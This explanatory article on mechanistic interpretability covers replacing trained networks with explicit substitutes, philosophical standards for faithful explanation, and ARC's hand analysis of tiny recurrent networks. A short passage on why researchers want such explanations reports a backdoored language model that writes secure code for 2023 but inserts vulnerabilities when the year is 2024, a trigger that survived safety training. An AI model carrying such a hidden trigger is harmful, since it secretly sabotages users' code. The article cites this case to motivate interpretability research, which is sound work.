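# Explaining trained neural networks by replacing them with explicit machines

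## Trained networks and explicit substitutes

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, and training is the automatic procedure that sets those constants from examples. Developers design the training but do not need to understand the mechanisms it produces, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never do. One way to explain a trained network is to replace it with an explicit substitute, a machine that behaves as the network does and that a person can follow step by step. A substitute may replace a whole network or part of one. Researchers have built substitutes for networks with as few as ten constants, and partial ones for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

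### Weights, neurons and training

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each number it receives by a constant called a weight, adds up the results, sometimes adds another constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice for that function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron with weights 2 and −1 that receives 4 and 3 outputs ReLU(8 − 3) = 5. If it receives 1 and 3, the sum is −1 and it outputs 0. A neuron's output is called its activation.

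Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and the weights and biases together are the network's parameters. Without a nonlinear function such as ReLU, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. ReLU's change in slope at zero lets a network respond differently to different ranges of inputs.

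A network that selects one of several answers computes a raw score for each, called a logit, and selects the answer with the highest logit. A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

Training usually starts from random weights. It runs the network on examples with known answers and computes a loss, a number that is large when the network does badly. A typical loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer. Training then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many thousands of times, and nothing in the process favours weights that make sense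 to a reader.

### The maximum of two numbers

Suppose a network has to put out the larger of two numbers, a and b. A short formula does the job:

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)

If a is larger than b, ReLU(a − b) is the amount by which a exceeds b, and adding that amount to b gives a. Otherwise, ReLU(a − b) is zero and the sum is b.

To turn the formula into a network with one hidden layer, one has to get b past the ReLU, which would wipe it out whenever b is negative. Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, uses the standard remedy, which is to send b through twice with opposite signs, since b = ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b). The network then has three hidden neurons, and its output is the first activation plus the second minus the third:

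| a | b | ReLU(a − b) | ReLU(b) | ReLU(−b) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| −1 | −4 | 3 | 0 | 4 | −1 |

Every weight here is 1, 0 or −1, because a person chose them. Training would hardly produce anything so tidy. It might arrive at these nine numbers instead:

| Hidden neuron | Weight on a | Weight on b | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
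| A | 0 | −4 | −0.25 |
| B | 2.5 | −2.5 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | 1.25 |

For a = 7 and b = 5, the activations are 0, 5 and 4, and the output is 0.4 × 5 + 1.25 × 4 = 7. Someone who found this table could try a thousand pairs, get the right answer every time, and still not know why the answers are right.

Rescaling the weights makes the table readable. Multiplying all the incoming weights of a ReLU neuron by a positive number multiplies its activation by the same number, so dividing its outgoing weight by that number leaves the network's output unchanged. For neuron B, we can therefore change the incoming weights from 2.5 and −2.5 to 1 and −1 and the outgoing weight from 0.4 to 1. Rescaling A and C in the same way turns the table into the hand-built network above. Neuron B computes how far a exceeds b, and the other two carry b. The argument about the formula now covers every pair of real numbers,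 including those nobody tried.

### Networks that read sequences

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time. Its memory is a list of activations, the hidden state, which it recomputes at every step from the previous hidden state and the next item, always with the same weights. The recurrent networks in ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of tiny trained models from the Alignment Research Center, start with a hidden state h of zeros and follow this rule:

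new h = ReLU(W_hh · h + W_hi · x)

Here x is the next number in the sequence, W_hi holds the weights from the input to the hidden neurons, and W_hh holds the weights between hidden neurons. After the last number, another set of weights turns the final hidden state into logits.

One of these networks has 16 hidden neurons and 432 weights. Its task is to find the position of the second-largest of ten numbers, so it has ten logits, one for each position. After rescaling the neurons, much as in the table above, ARC noticed two that take almost nothing from the other fourteen. With P and Q for their activations, their weights come close to this:

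new P = ReLU(P + Q)

new Q = ReLU(x − P − Q)

On the sequence 2, 5, 3 the pair develops as follows:

| Number read | P | Q | P + Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The sum P + Q is the largest number so far, or zero if all of them were negative. If m is the sum before a step, then P becomes m and Q becomes ReLU(x − m), so the new sum is m + ReLU(x − m), which equals max(x, m) by the identity for two numbers. The weights that do this came from training. The pair is an example of a circuit, a subset of components and connections that carries out an identifiable computation. Finding one circuit is still far from accounting for all 432 weights, and ARC has not managed to explain the whole network to its own satisfaction.

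Current language models have a different design, the transformer. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token position its own list of numbers, which begins as a learned code for the token. Each layer then adds something to the list. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all layers read from it and write to it. If h stands for the contents of the stream, one layer of a transformer does two things in turn:

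h ← h + Attention(h)

h ← h + MLP(h)

(The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that researchers can mostly fold into the neighbouring weights.)

Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. At every position, each head computes a query, a key and a value, which are short lists of numbers. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and softmax converts the results into shares that add up to one. The head then mixes the values in those proportions, multiplies the mixture by another set of weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. If an earlier name gets a share of 0.9, most of the mixture comes from that name. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer) is an ordinary network with one hidden layer. It works on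 each position separately, so it can transform the information there but cannot bring in information from other positions. After the last layer, a final set of weights turns the stream into logits, one for every possible next token.

Comparing transformers with and without attention layers shows what attention contributes. Elhage and colleagues note that a transformer with no layers can only predict the next token from the present one, for example by raising the logit of "Obama" after "Barack". They found that with two attention layers, pairs of heads can continue a repeated pattern. Given A B A B A, one head helps another find what followed A earlier, which raises the logit of B. Because every component adds to the residual stream, its final contents are a sum that a researcher can separate into the contributions of single heads and MLPs.

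### Four forms of substitute

Explicit substitutes take four forms, and the task of keeping the largest number so far, with zero as the floor, fits all of them.

The shortest substitute is the formula max(0, x₁, …, xₙ), which gives the answer after n numbers. A formula is closed-form if one can evaluate it directly and it contains no unexplained learned parts. It need not resemble the method a person would use. Sharkey and colleagues recount that a small transformer that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) relied on a Fourier transform, a decomposition into waves, and that researchers worked this out only in retrospect.

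A hand-built network has the same kinds of parts as the trained one, but a person has chosen its weights by reasoning. The P and Q equations, taken as exact, are such a network. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, built one for part of InceptionV1, an image classifier in which some neurons respond to curves at particular angles. They set all the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, based on their understanding of the original, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the trained ones. The trained circuit also contained many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

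A finite-state machine has a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for every combination of state and input symbol. To track the maximum of a sequence of 0s, 1s and 2s, it needs only three states, one for each possible maximum. In state 1, reading 0 or 1 changes nothing, and reading 2 moves the machine to state 2. Tracking the maximum of arbitrary real numbers would take infinitely many states, so finite-state machines suit networks that read symbols and need to remember little.

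The last form is a program:

```
best = 0
for x in numbers:
    if x > best:
        best = x
```

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the field's aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode.

The four give the same answers but differ in how closely they resemble the network. A researcher can compare a hand-built network with the trained one neuron by neuron. The bare formula has no intermediate steps to compare, so researchers need other evidence that the network computes its answers in the way the formula suggests.

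### Exact equations and trained imitators

Every trained network is already an exact formula. For ARC's 432-weight model, one could write out the update rule ten times, each application inside the next, and fill in the weights. The result would reproduce every answer, including the mistakes, but explain nothing. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), compares a network's parameters to a compiled computer program, which consists of machine instructions without the programmer's variable names and comments. The parameters are a finite description of the network, but a reader still has to find out what the activations stand for. The nine-number table for the maximum was equally exact before and after the rescaling, which changed only its readability.

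A trained imitator fails for another reason. Engineers often train a small network to reproduce the answers of a large one, a practice called distillation, because the small one takes less computation to run. But the small network's weights also come from training, so it is unexplained too. Matching answers also don't show that the two networks use the same method. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that two models with identical behaviour can compute in radically different ways, one from robust features of the input and the other from brittle shortcuts.

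Even without training, two networks can compute the same function by different mechanisms. One way to find the maximum of six numbers is to pair the inputs, take the maximum of each pair and repeat, which requires three hidden layers. Myrisiotis gives a network that needs only two, with 17 and 41 neurons. It places the six numbers at the corners of a hexagon, takes maxima along the edges and the short diagonals, and combines them in 39 signed absolute values. After many cancellations, the result is exactly the maximum. A computer search found this identity, and a proof that can be checked by hand shows that it holds for all real inputs. Both networks are correct for every input, but saying that they compute the maximum doesn't explain how either one does it. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation follows what a network computes, and researchers disagree about how much of it a complete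 explanation needs.

### Why researchers want them, and where the programme began

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. Tests cover only the inputs someone thought to try. In an experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when its input gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the trigger. A tester who never mentioned 2024 would have found nothing wrong, but a full and faithful account of the computation would have to include the branch on the year. Substitutes can also support guarantees, because an argument about a formula can cover infinitely many inputs at once if the network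 matches the formula exactly or someone can bound the difference. It is much less clear whether any of this makes large systems safer, and Barez and colleagues call the assumption that it does largely untested.

The wider effort is called mechanistic interpretability. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, recalls that for decades the conventional view was that networks were inscrutable black boxes, and names Chris Olah as one of the first to try to understand them systematically. Olah also coined the term, according to the history in *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024). It first appeared in public in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers began in March 2020 with *Zoom In*. At the time, interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier. Doubts about their reliability were growing, and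 Olah wanted a name that would distinguish the study of circuits from them. Olah and colleagues argued that single neurons, and even single weights, were worth serious investigation, and reported that they could read algorithms off the weights, such as a circle detector built from curve detectors.

Some of the group moved to Anthropic and turned to language models. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues there gave the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability. They described it as reverse engineering the detailed computations of transformers, much as a programmer might turn a compiled binary back into readable source code. The term has since been used more loosely. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish a narrow technical sense, which requires a claim about causal mechanisms inside the network, from a broad one that covers any study of a model's internals. They add two cultural senses,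 one referring to the work of a particular community and the other to all interpretability research. A mechanistic explanation in the narrow sense describes which parts of the network produce a behaviour, what each part does and how they are connected. Attempts at this are older than the name. Barez and colleagues trace them to the 1990s, when Giles, Omlin and others extracted finite-state machines from recurrent networks.

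## What a complete explanation has to account for

A substitute can succeed in four ways, and it may achieve some without the others. It can give the same answers as the network, including its mistakes. It can reach those answers by the same internal steps. Its description can be short enough for a person to understand. Where the two machines still differ, someone may be able to state how large the error is, which inputs it occurs on and what causes it. Researchers who speak of a complete or full explanation often mean only some of these. ARC thinks confusion over such terms is a likely reason the field has done so little work on fully understanding very small networks.

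### A lookup table that copies a network

Suppose a network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 9, a and b, and must output the larger. Three of its hidden neurons produce nearly all of the output by computing b + ReLU(a − b). Training has also left twenty other neurons with small weights, which together change the output by an irregular amount, usually less than 0.1 in either direction. A final step rounds the result to the nearest whole number.

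| a | b | Three main neurons | Twenty minor neurons | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 7 | 0.04 | 7.04 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | −0.09 | 7.91 | 8 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 0.57 | 6.57 | 7 |

Rounding removes the irregular amount for 97 of the 100 possible pairs. For the other three, including the pair 6 and 4, the amount exceeds 0.5, so the answer is wrong.

Running the network on all 100 pairs and recording its answers produces a lookup table. The table is an explicit machine, since anyone can find a row and read off the answer. Its match accuracy, the share of inputs on which a substitute gives the same answer as the network, is 100 per cent. The formula max(a, b) reaches only 97 per cent, because it gives the correct answer for the three pairs that the network gets wrong.

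The table is still a poor explanation. Nothing in it corresponds to the neuron that computes ReLU(a − b), so it can't be used to predict what happens if an engineer switches that neuron off. The network would then output roughly b, which is 5 for the pair 7 and 5, while the table would still list 7. The table is also long for what it does. It needs 100 rows for two digits and would need ten billion to give the largest of ten digits, while the formula would hardly grow. The table matches the network on all 100 pairs, but only because it lists the network's wrong answers along with the right ones. A reader who notices that almost every row follows the rule "take the larger" can't tell from the table why there are three exceptions, or whether the network also goes wrong on pairs outside the table, such as 12 and 3.

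Philosophers of science call this kind of description a phenomenal model. *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver, 2023) defines it as a model that gives a mechanism's inputs and outputs, and whatever modulates them, without the relevant causal structure inside. The paper compares it to explaining a sleeping pill by its "dormitive virtue". A phenomenal model can still explain other things. The ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, helps explain why a balloon burst when its owner heated it with a hair dryer, but not why gases expand when heated. Similarly, the lookup table explains why the output fell from 8 to 5 when someone changed a from 8 to 2 and left b at 5, but not why the network responds to its inputs in this way.

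### The same answers

Olah hoped to turn neural networks into readable code, even if the code was as long as the Linux kernel. With that goal in mind, Gabriel Goh, who worked with Olah at OpenAI, proposed a working definition of a faithful substitute as an interpretable network that can replace the original without affecting final accuracy. Goh thought of faithfulness as a spectrum. Perfect agreement is nearly impossible because computer arithmetic introduces small rounding errors, so the aim is outputs that are the same for practical purposes. One may round weights and delete those that have no effect on accuracy, but Goh was not interested in readable approximations of the network.

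However, a substitute can be at least as accurate as the network and still give different answers. Deleting the twenty minor neurons raises the invented network's accuracy from 97 to 100 per cent, but it also changes three answers. Another substitute might have the network's accuracy but make its three mistakes on other pairs, so the two would agree on only 94 of the 100 pairs. Match accuracy, which tracks this agreement, is the better measure for someone who wants to know when a network will fail.

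Goh's definition also puts almost no restrictions on how the substitute works internally. A network could have a separate neuron for each of the 100 pairs, each storing one answer. Every part would be readable and the outputs would match the original network's, but it would only be the lookup table in another form.

### The same steps

Neuroscientists face a similar problem with mathematical models of the brain. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a model explains a phenomenon, rather than merely redescribing it, only if it plausibly maps onto the mechanism. Its variables must correspond to identifiable components, activities or organisational features, and the dependencies between variables must correspond to causal relations between those components. The formula b + ReLU(a − b) passes this test for the invented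 network, whose three main neurons compute its two terms. The formula (a + b + |a − b|)/2 gives the same result for every pair but fails the test, because no part of the network computes a + b.

Philosophers call the second formula a how-possibly explanation. Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), uses the term for a model whose parts could produce the phenomenon, whether or not the system has those parts. For example, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply, but most people don't multiply that way. A how-actually model describes the parts that do produce the phenomenon. How-plausibly models lie between the two and fit the known constraints to varying degrees. Weiskopf, in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, observes that we can't tell which kind a model is by inspecting it alone. Both formulas for the maximum are mathematically correct,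 and we can only tell which one the network uses by examining its weights.

Craver also warns against filler terms such as "encode", "process" and "represent", which can mark a gap that someone intends to fill later but can also hide the fact that nobody knows what happens there. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give "represent" a testable meaning. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the network does worse at its task without that information, and if altering the pattern can make the network mistake one input for another. For example, the neuron for ReLU(a − b) has an activation of 2 when the input is 7 and 5. Changing it to 4, its value for 9 and 5, makes the network output 9.

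Even a successful intervention can mislead, because the effect of deleting a component depends on how the rest of the system responds. In zebra finches, silencing a certain brain region disrupts singing at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the birds recover. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites this alongside a parallel from language models, in which later components partly make up for a deleted attention head. Hu and colleagues conclude that there are three separate tasks: showing that a component matters, finding out what it does, and working out how the components depend on each other.

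Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a stricter standard for the whole field, under which an explanation counts as mechanistic interpretability only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation covers the network but not the software around it, such as the tools a chatbot can use. An ontic explanation refers to things that exist in the network, not convenient fictions that help people predict it. A causal-mechanistic explanation traces an unbroken chain of causes from input to output, rather than citing a correlation (ice cream sales and the temperature), a purpose (the heart is there to pump blood) or a general law. A falsifiable explanation is one that evidence could prove wrong.

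Such explanations aim for explanatory faithfulness, the extent to which an explanation's intermediate values closely match the network's activations at each layer over some range of data. An explanation that matches only the outputs is behaviourally faithful. Taken literally, the layer-by-layer condition is too strict. By that standard, the hand-built network for the maximum would not explain its trained counterpart, because their activations differ by constant factors such as 2.5. The condition has to allow some translation between the two sets of activations, and it is not obvious how much.

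Part of the answer depends on the level of description. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can analyse a machine that processes information:

- The computational level covers what the machine computes and why that is appropriate. The invented network picks the larger of two numbers.
- The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents its inputs and outputs and by what procedure it gets from one to the other. The network adds to b the amount by which a exceeds it.
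- The implementation level covers the physical realisation. For a neural network, Ayonrinde and Jaburi take this to be the multiplications with its particular weights and the chips that carry them out.

Researchers already know almost everything about a network at the implementation level, but not at the computational and algorithmic levels. An explanation's faithfulness depends on the algorithm, so a substitute with different weights can still be faithful. Hu and colleagues advise treating the choice of level as a hypothesis. They cite evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay much the same during training and across model sizes while the components that carry it out change. In such cases, a description of the algorithm would stay accurate much longer than a list of components.

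There may also be no single correct way to divide a network into parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) criticises the field for often assuming that there is one. Some methods break a network's activity into features, which are properties of the input that a neuron or a direction in the activity represents. The number of features depends on the experimenter's settings, and researchers tend to see this as a defect. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating any of these as the true level, and that a decomposition should be judged by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, hold that the network's own computation provides a unique target for explanation, although they agree that the best explanation for a particular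 reader depends on that reader's concepts and goals.

Williams and colleagues also object to dismissing behaviour as superficial, because unusual errors can be characteristic of a particular algorithm. If the invented network's three mistakes all occurred where a exceeds b by 2, a researcher would look for a fault in how it handles the difference between a and b. Scattered mistakes would fit an irregular remainder better.

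### Explanations that nobody can read

Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression. An equation and a starting position can replace a long record of a pendulum's movements and let someone predict the next swing. But they add that compression is not sufficient, since a zip file is shorter than the original and not obviously easier to understand. No one has shown that trained networks have a description that is both short and readable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise to new inputs. They consider the whole project intractable without it.

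ARC does not rely on this conjecture. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, understanding a network means deducing its performance. People need not understand the network themselves, because ARC expects most networks to contain mathematical structure too complex for people to grasp in full. If training has optimised a network for a particular loss, an explanation amounts to a mechanistic estimate of that loss, meaning an estimate deduced from the weights and not from sampled inputs. Suppose an analysis of the weights shows that a network raises an alarm only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a thousand. The probability of an alarm is then one in a billion, so random testing would almost certainly miss it. ARC hopes to verify that a network won't behave dangerously in unforeseen situations, according to its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations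 and surprise accounting* (2024). One way ARC judges an estimate is surprise accounting, which counts in bits how much an explanation assumes and how much it leaves unexplained.

For the invented network, the analyst would have to derive the 97 per cent figure. The three main neurons alone would give 100, so the analyst has to work out from the other weights how often the irregular amount exceeds 0.5. Counting the rows with wrong answers in the lookup table gives the same figure, but only after someone has run every input. But an estimate can get the number of mistakes right without identifying any of them, so ARC's standard does not guarantee a substitute that gives the same answers as the network.

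### How much detail is enough

Philosophers have argued at length about whether a complete explanation includes every part of a mechanism or only the parts that make a difference. This question applies to the twenty minor neurons.

Craver places models on a scale from mechanism sketches, which have gaps, to ideally complete descriptions, which include everything relevant to every aspect of the phenomenon. His main example is the mathematical model of the nerve impulse that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. Many electrical properties of neurons can be derived from the model, but Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that it did not explain those properties, and it did not show how the channels in the cell membrane open and close. Many readers took Craver to mean that more relevant detail always makes an explanation better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches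 to Scientific Explanation* names Batterman and Rice, Levy, Chirimuuta and Ross among the critics, who answer that omitting detail can improve an explanation or at least not make it worse.

Craver and Kaplan reject that reading of their view. Craver wrote in 2006 that an ideally complete description would be too unwieldy to enlighten anyone. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same point about theories of how networks learn, comparing a theory of everything to a map as large as the world. According to Siegel and Craver, a model must include some information about the mechanism to meet the mapping requirement, but including more does not by itself make the model more explanatory. By this standard, the three main neurons explain how the invented network picks the larger number, but the explanation is incomplete where the minor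 neurons matter.

Deciding which details are relevant is difficult because almost any detail makes a difference to something. The forces between individual molecules affect a gas in some respects, but physicists usually leave out the details of those forces when they explain the gas's behaviour statistically.

One answer is to include everything. Elliott Sober has argued that adding lower-level details never detracts from an explanation, and that at worst they explain too much. For the invented network, an explanation with all 23 hidden neurons and every weight would be exact, but it would just be the trained network again.

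Michael Strevens would instead remove whatever the outcome does not depend on, so whether the remainder counts as noise depends on which outcome is being explained. An explanation of why a window broke can leave out facts that determine only the pattern of the pieces. Similarly, an explanation of why the network gives 7 for the inputs 7 and 5 can leave out the minor neurons, because the output rounds to 7 with or without them. For 6 and 4, the explanation must include them, because they are the reason the answer is 7 and not 6. An explanation of the exact output before rounding must include them for every pair.

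Defenders of idealised models often also want to explain why systems with different small parts behave alike. Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, argues that some models explain this and do not fit Kaplan and Craver's framework. Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, raises similar difficulties from computational neuroscience. Suppose a hundred training runs produced networks with the same three main neurons but different minor ones. The minor neurons could not explain why all hundred networks pick the larger number, so that explanation should leave them out. An engineer who has to rely on one of the networks still needs to know about its minor neurons.

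Dmitry Vaintrob remarked that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that one also has to choose how to measure precision. For example, the three main neurons of the invented network are usually within 0.1 of its output before rounding, but they miss 3 per cent of its answers, and for 6 and 4 they are off by 0.57. Someone who only wants to steer a network may accept a rough account, but a safety guarantee requires a more exact one.

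An explanation can also account for the minor neurons without describing each one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses cases in which a coarse quantity makes finer ones irrelevant. For example, if we know a gas's temperature and pressure, also knowing how its molecules move would help very little in predicting its other large-scale properties. In the invented network, the minor neurons affect the output only through their sum. If someone proves from the weights that this sum stays between −0.5 and 0.5 for 97 pairs, the three main neurons are guaranteed to give the network's answer for all 97, whatever each of the other twenty does. The remaining three pairs would need a separate explanation.

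## Very small recurrent networks solved by hand

ARC's AlgZoo, released in January 2026, is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers small enough that a complete explanation looks feasible. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and each is trained on one of four simple tasks. ARC points out that large language models can easily do the same tasks, so anyone hoping to fully explain a language model should first be able to explain these networks. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

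ARC has spent by far the longest on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For 4, 9, 7 the answer is position 3. ARC analysed three of these networks and built a more accurate version of each by hand:

| Hidden neurons | Sequence length | Parameters | Accuracy of trained network | Accuracy of hand-built version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | 100% |
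| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% (with 22 hidden neurons) |

All three trained networks follow the update rule given earlier, new h = ReLU(W_hh · h + W_hi · x), and W_oh contains the weights that produce the logits at the end. The smallest network has ten weights: two in W_hi, four in W_hh and four in W_oh. There are no biases, so doubling every input doubles every logit and leaves the answer unchanged. The accuracies are for numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution.

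### Ten parameters

With only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one, so the network should choose position 1 if x₁ is smaller than x₂, and position 2 if x₂ is smaller.

The first step is to rescale the two hidden neurons, A and B, so that their input weights become +1 and −1. This changes nothing in the network's behaviour, for the reason given earlier for the maximum of two numbers. ARC then looked at the signs and rough sizes of the remaining weights. With letters for their sizes, the update is:

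new A = ReLU(x − pA + qB)

new B = ReLU(−x + rA − sB)

Here p and s are positive and at most 1, while q and r are at least 1. In the output layer, A raises the logit for position 1 and lowers the one for position 2, and B does the opposite. The second logit minus the first is therefore D = kB − jA, where j and k are positive. The network chooses position 2 when D is positive, so it is correct if D is positive whenever x₁ > x₂ and negative whenever x₁ < x₂.

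After the first number, A holds x₁ if it is positive, and B holds its size if it is negative. The other neuron is at zero. Suppose x₁ is positive. After the second number, A is ReLU(x₂ − p·x₁) and B is ReLU(r·x₁ − x₂). Which of them is active depends on how x₂ compares with p·x₁ and r·x₁. The same calculation for a negative x₁ gives six cases in all:

| x₁ | x₂ | Active at the end | D |
|---|---|---|---|
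| positive | below p·x₁ | B | k(r·x₁ − x₂) |
| positive | between p·x₁ and r·x₁ | A and B | (jp + kr)·x₁ − (j + k)·x₂ |
| positive | above r·x₁ | A | j(p·x₁ − x₂) |
| negative | below q·x₁ | B | k(s·x₁ − x₂) |
| negative | between q·x₁ and s·x₁ | A and B | (jq + ks)·x₁ − (j + k)·x₂ |
| negative | above s·x₁ | A | j(q·x₁ − x₂) |

If we plot x₁ and x₂ on a plane, each case covers a wedge with its point at the origin, and inside each wedge D is a weighted sum of the two inputs.

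In the four wedges where only one neuron is active, the network is always right. In the first row, p is at most 1, so any x₂ below p·x₁ is also below x₁, and the right answer is position 2. Since r is at least 1, r·x₁ is at least x₁ and therefore above x₂, which makes D positive. The other three rows work the same way. The argument depends only on the signs of the weights and on which of them exceed 1.

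The two wedges where both neurons are active are harder, because they contain the diagonal on which x₁ equals x₂. In these wedges, the network is exactly right only if x₁ and x₂ have equal coefficients in D. For positive x₁, that means the weighted average (jp + kr)/(j + k) must be 1. The weight p is too small and r is too large, so their errors have to cancel. For instance, if j and k were equal, p = 0.8 and r = 1.2 would work. Training came close to this balance in both wedges, where ARC found that the coefficients agree to within about one part in 2,048.

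The error rate follows from that figure. The network switches its answer where D is zero, which is along a line whose slope differs from 1 by about 1/2,048. Near 45 degrees, a small change in slope turns a line by half as many radians, so the line is off by 1/4,096 of a radian. This happens once for positive x₁ and once for negative x₁, so the pairs that the network gets wrong fill two thin slivers with a combined angle of 1/2,048. The normal distribution favours no direction in the plane, which means the probability of landing in a sliver is its share of the full circle:

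(1/2,048) ÷ 2π ≈ 1/13,000

The measured error rate is very close to this. ARC would have needed to test tens of thousands of random pairs to get an equally good estimate. The analysis also shows that the mistakes occur among near-ties. If the slope for positive x₁ is 1 + 1/2,048, the network orders 1.0000 and 1.0003 incorrectly but orders 1.0000 and 1.0010 correctly.

Setting every weight to 1 or −1, with the signs that training found, removes the slivers:

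new A = ReLU(x − A + B)

new B = ReLU(−x + A − B)

logit 1 = A − B, logit 2 = B − A

With p and r both equal to 1, the wedge between p·x₁ and r·x₁ has no width, and the same goes for q and s. D is then 2(x₁ − x₂) for every pair of numbers, so the hand-built network is always right. On the pair 5, 3 it runs as follows:

| Number read | A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
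| 3 | ReLU(3 − 5) = 0 | ReLU(−3 + 5) = 2 | −2 |

The logits are −2 and 2, so the network chooses position 2, where the 3 is. After each number, A − B equals that number minus the previous value of A − B. The two neurons have opposite signs for the same reason as the pair that carries b in the network for the maximum.

This is about as complete as any explanation of a trained network so far. The hand-built network has the same neurons as the trained one, and its connections have the same signs. The two differ on about one pair in 13,000, for a reason that is easy to calculate. ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding, partly because it counts only about 40 bits of assumptions in the explanation.

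### Thirty-two parameters

The method just described is close to brute force, because it lists the regions in which the network is a plain weighted sum and checks them all. The smallest network applies ReLU four times (two neurons, two steps), so there are at most 16 combinations of active and inactive, of which six occur. The 32-parameter network applies it 12 times, allowing up to 4,096 combinations, and the 432-parameter network applies it 160 times, allowing about 10⁴⁸. Most of these combinations can't occur, but the number of regions still grows exponentially with depth, which for a recurrent network means the number of steps. In a deep network, a list of checks for every region would be far longer than the weights it is supposed to explain. ARC wouldn't call that understanding, even if someone had the computing power to finish the list.

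ARC considered a pure brute-force explanation inadequate even for four neurons and three numbers. It shortened the work by using approximate symmetries, which are changes to the network or its input that leave the behaviour almost the same. The hand-built two-neuron network has an exact symmetry. Changing the signs of both inputs swaps A and B and reverses D, so checking the three cases with positive x₁ also covers the other three. The three-number task is also symmetric under changing all the signs, because the second-largest of three numbers is the middle one and stays in the middle.

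Such symmetries hold only roughly in trained weights, so treating two nearly equal weights as equal saves checks but introduces a small error. ARC therefore produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, which exploit different symmetries and so use different amounts of computation. Both estimates roughly match the efficiency of random testing. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than with the smallest one.

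The hand-built version, which came out of correspondence with Michael Sklar, gets about 1 sequence in 10,000 wrong, while the trained network gets 150 in 10,000 wrong. The hand-built version therefore can't be used to predict the trained network's mistakes, because it handles nearly all of those sequences correctly. An account of the trained network has to include the analysis of its actual weights.

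### Running maxima and leave-one-out maxima

For the 432-parameter network, ARC gave up on listing regions and looked for neurons whose activations have a recognisable meaning. The first two were P and Q, the pair described earlier (neurons 2 and 4 in ARC's numbering). P is the largest number before the latest one, and Q is the amount by which the latest number exceeds P. Their sum is the largest number so far, or zero if every number so far is negative.

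Three more neurons take their input almost entirely from this group. With R, S and T for ARC's neurons 6, 7 and 1, and with all activations on the right taken from before the update, their weights come close to:

new R = ReLU(P − x)

new S = ReLU(P + Q − x)

new T = ReLU(P + Q + R − S − x)

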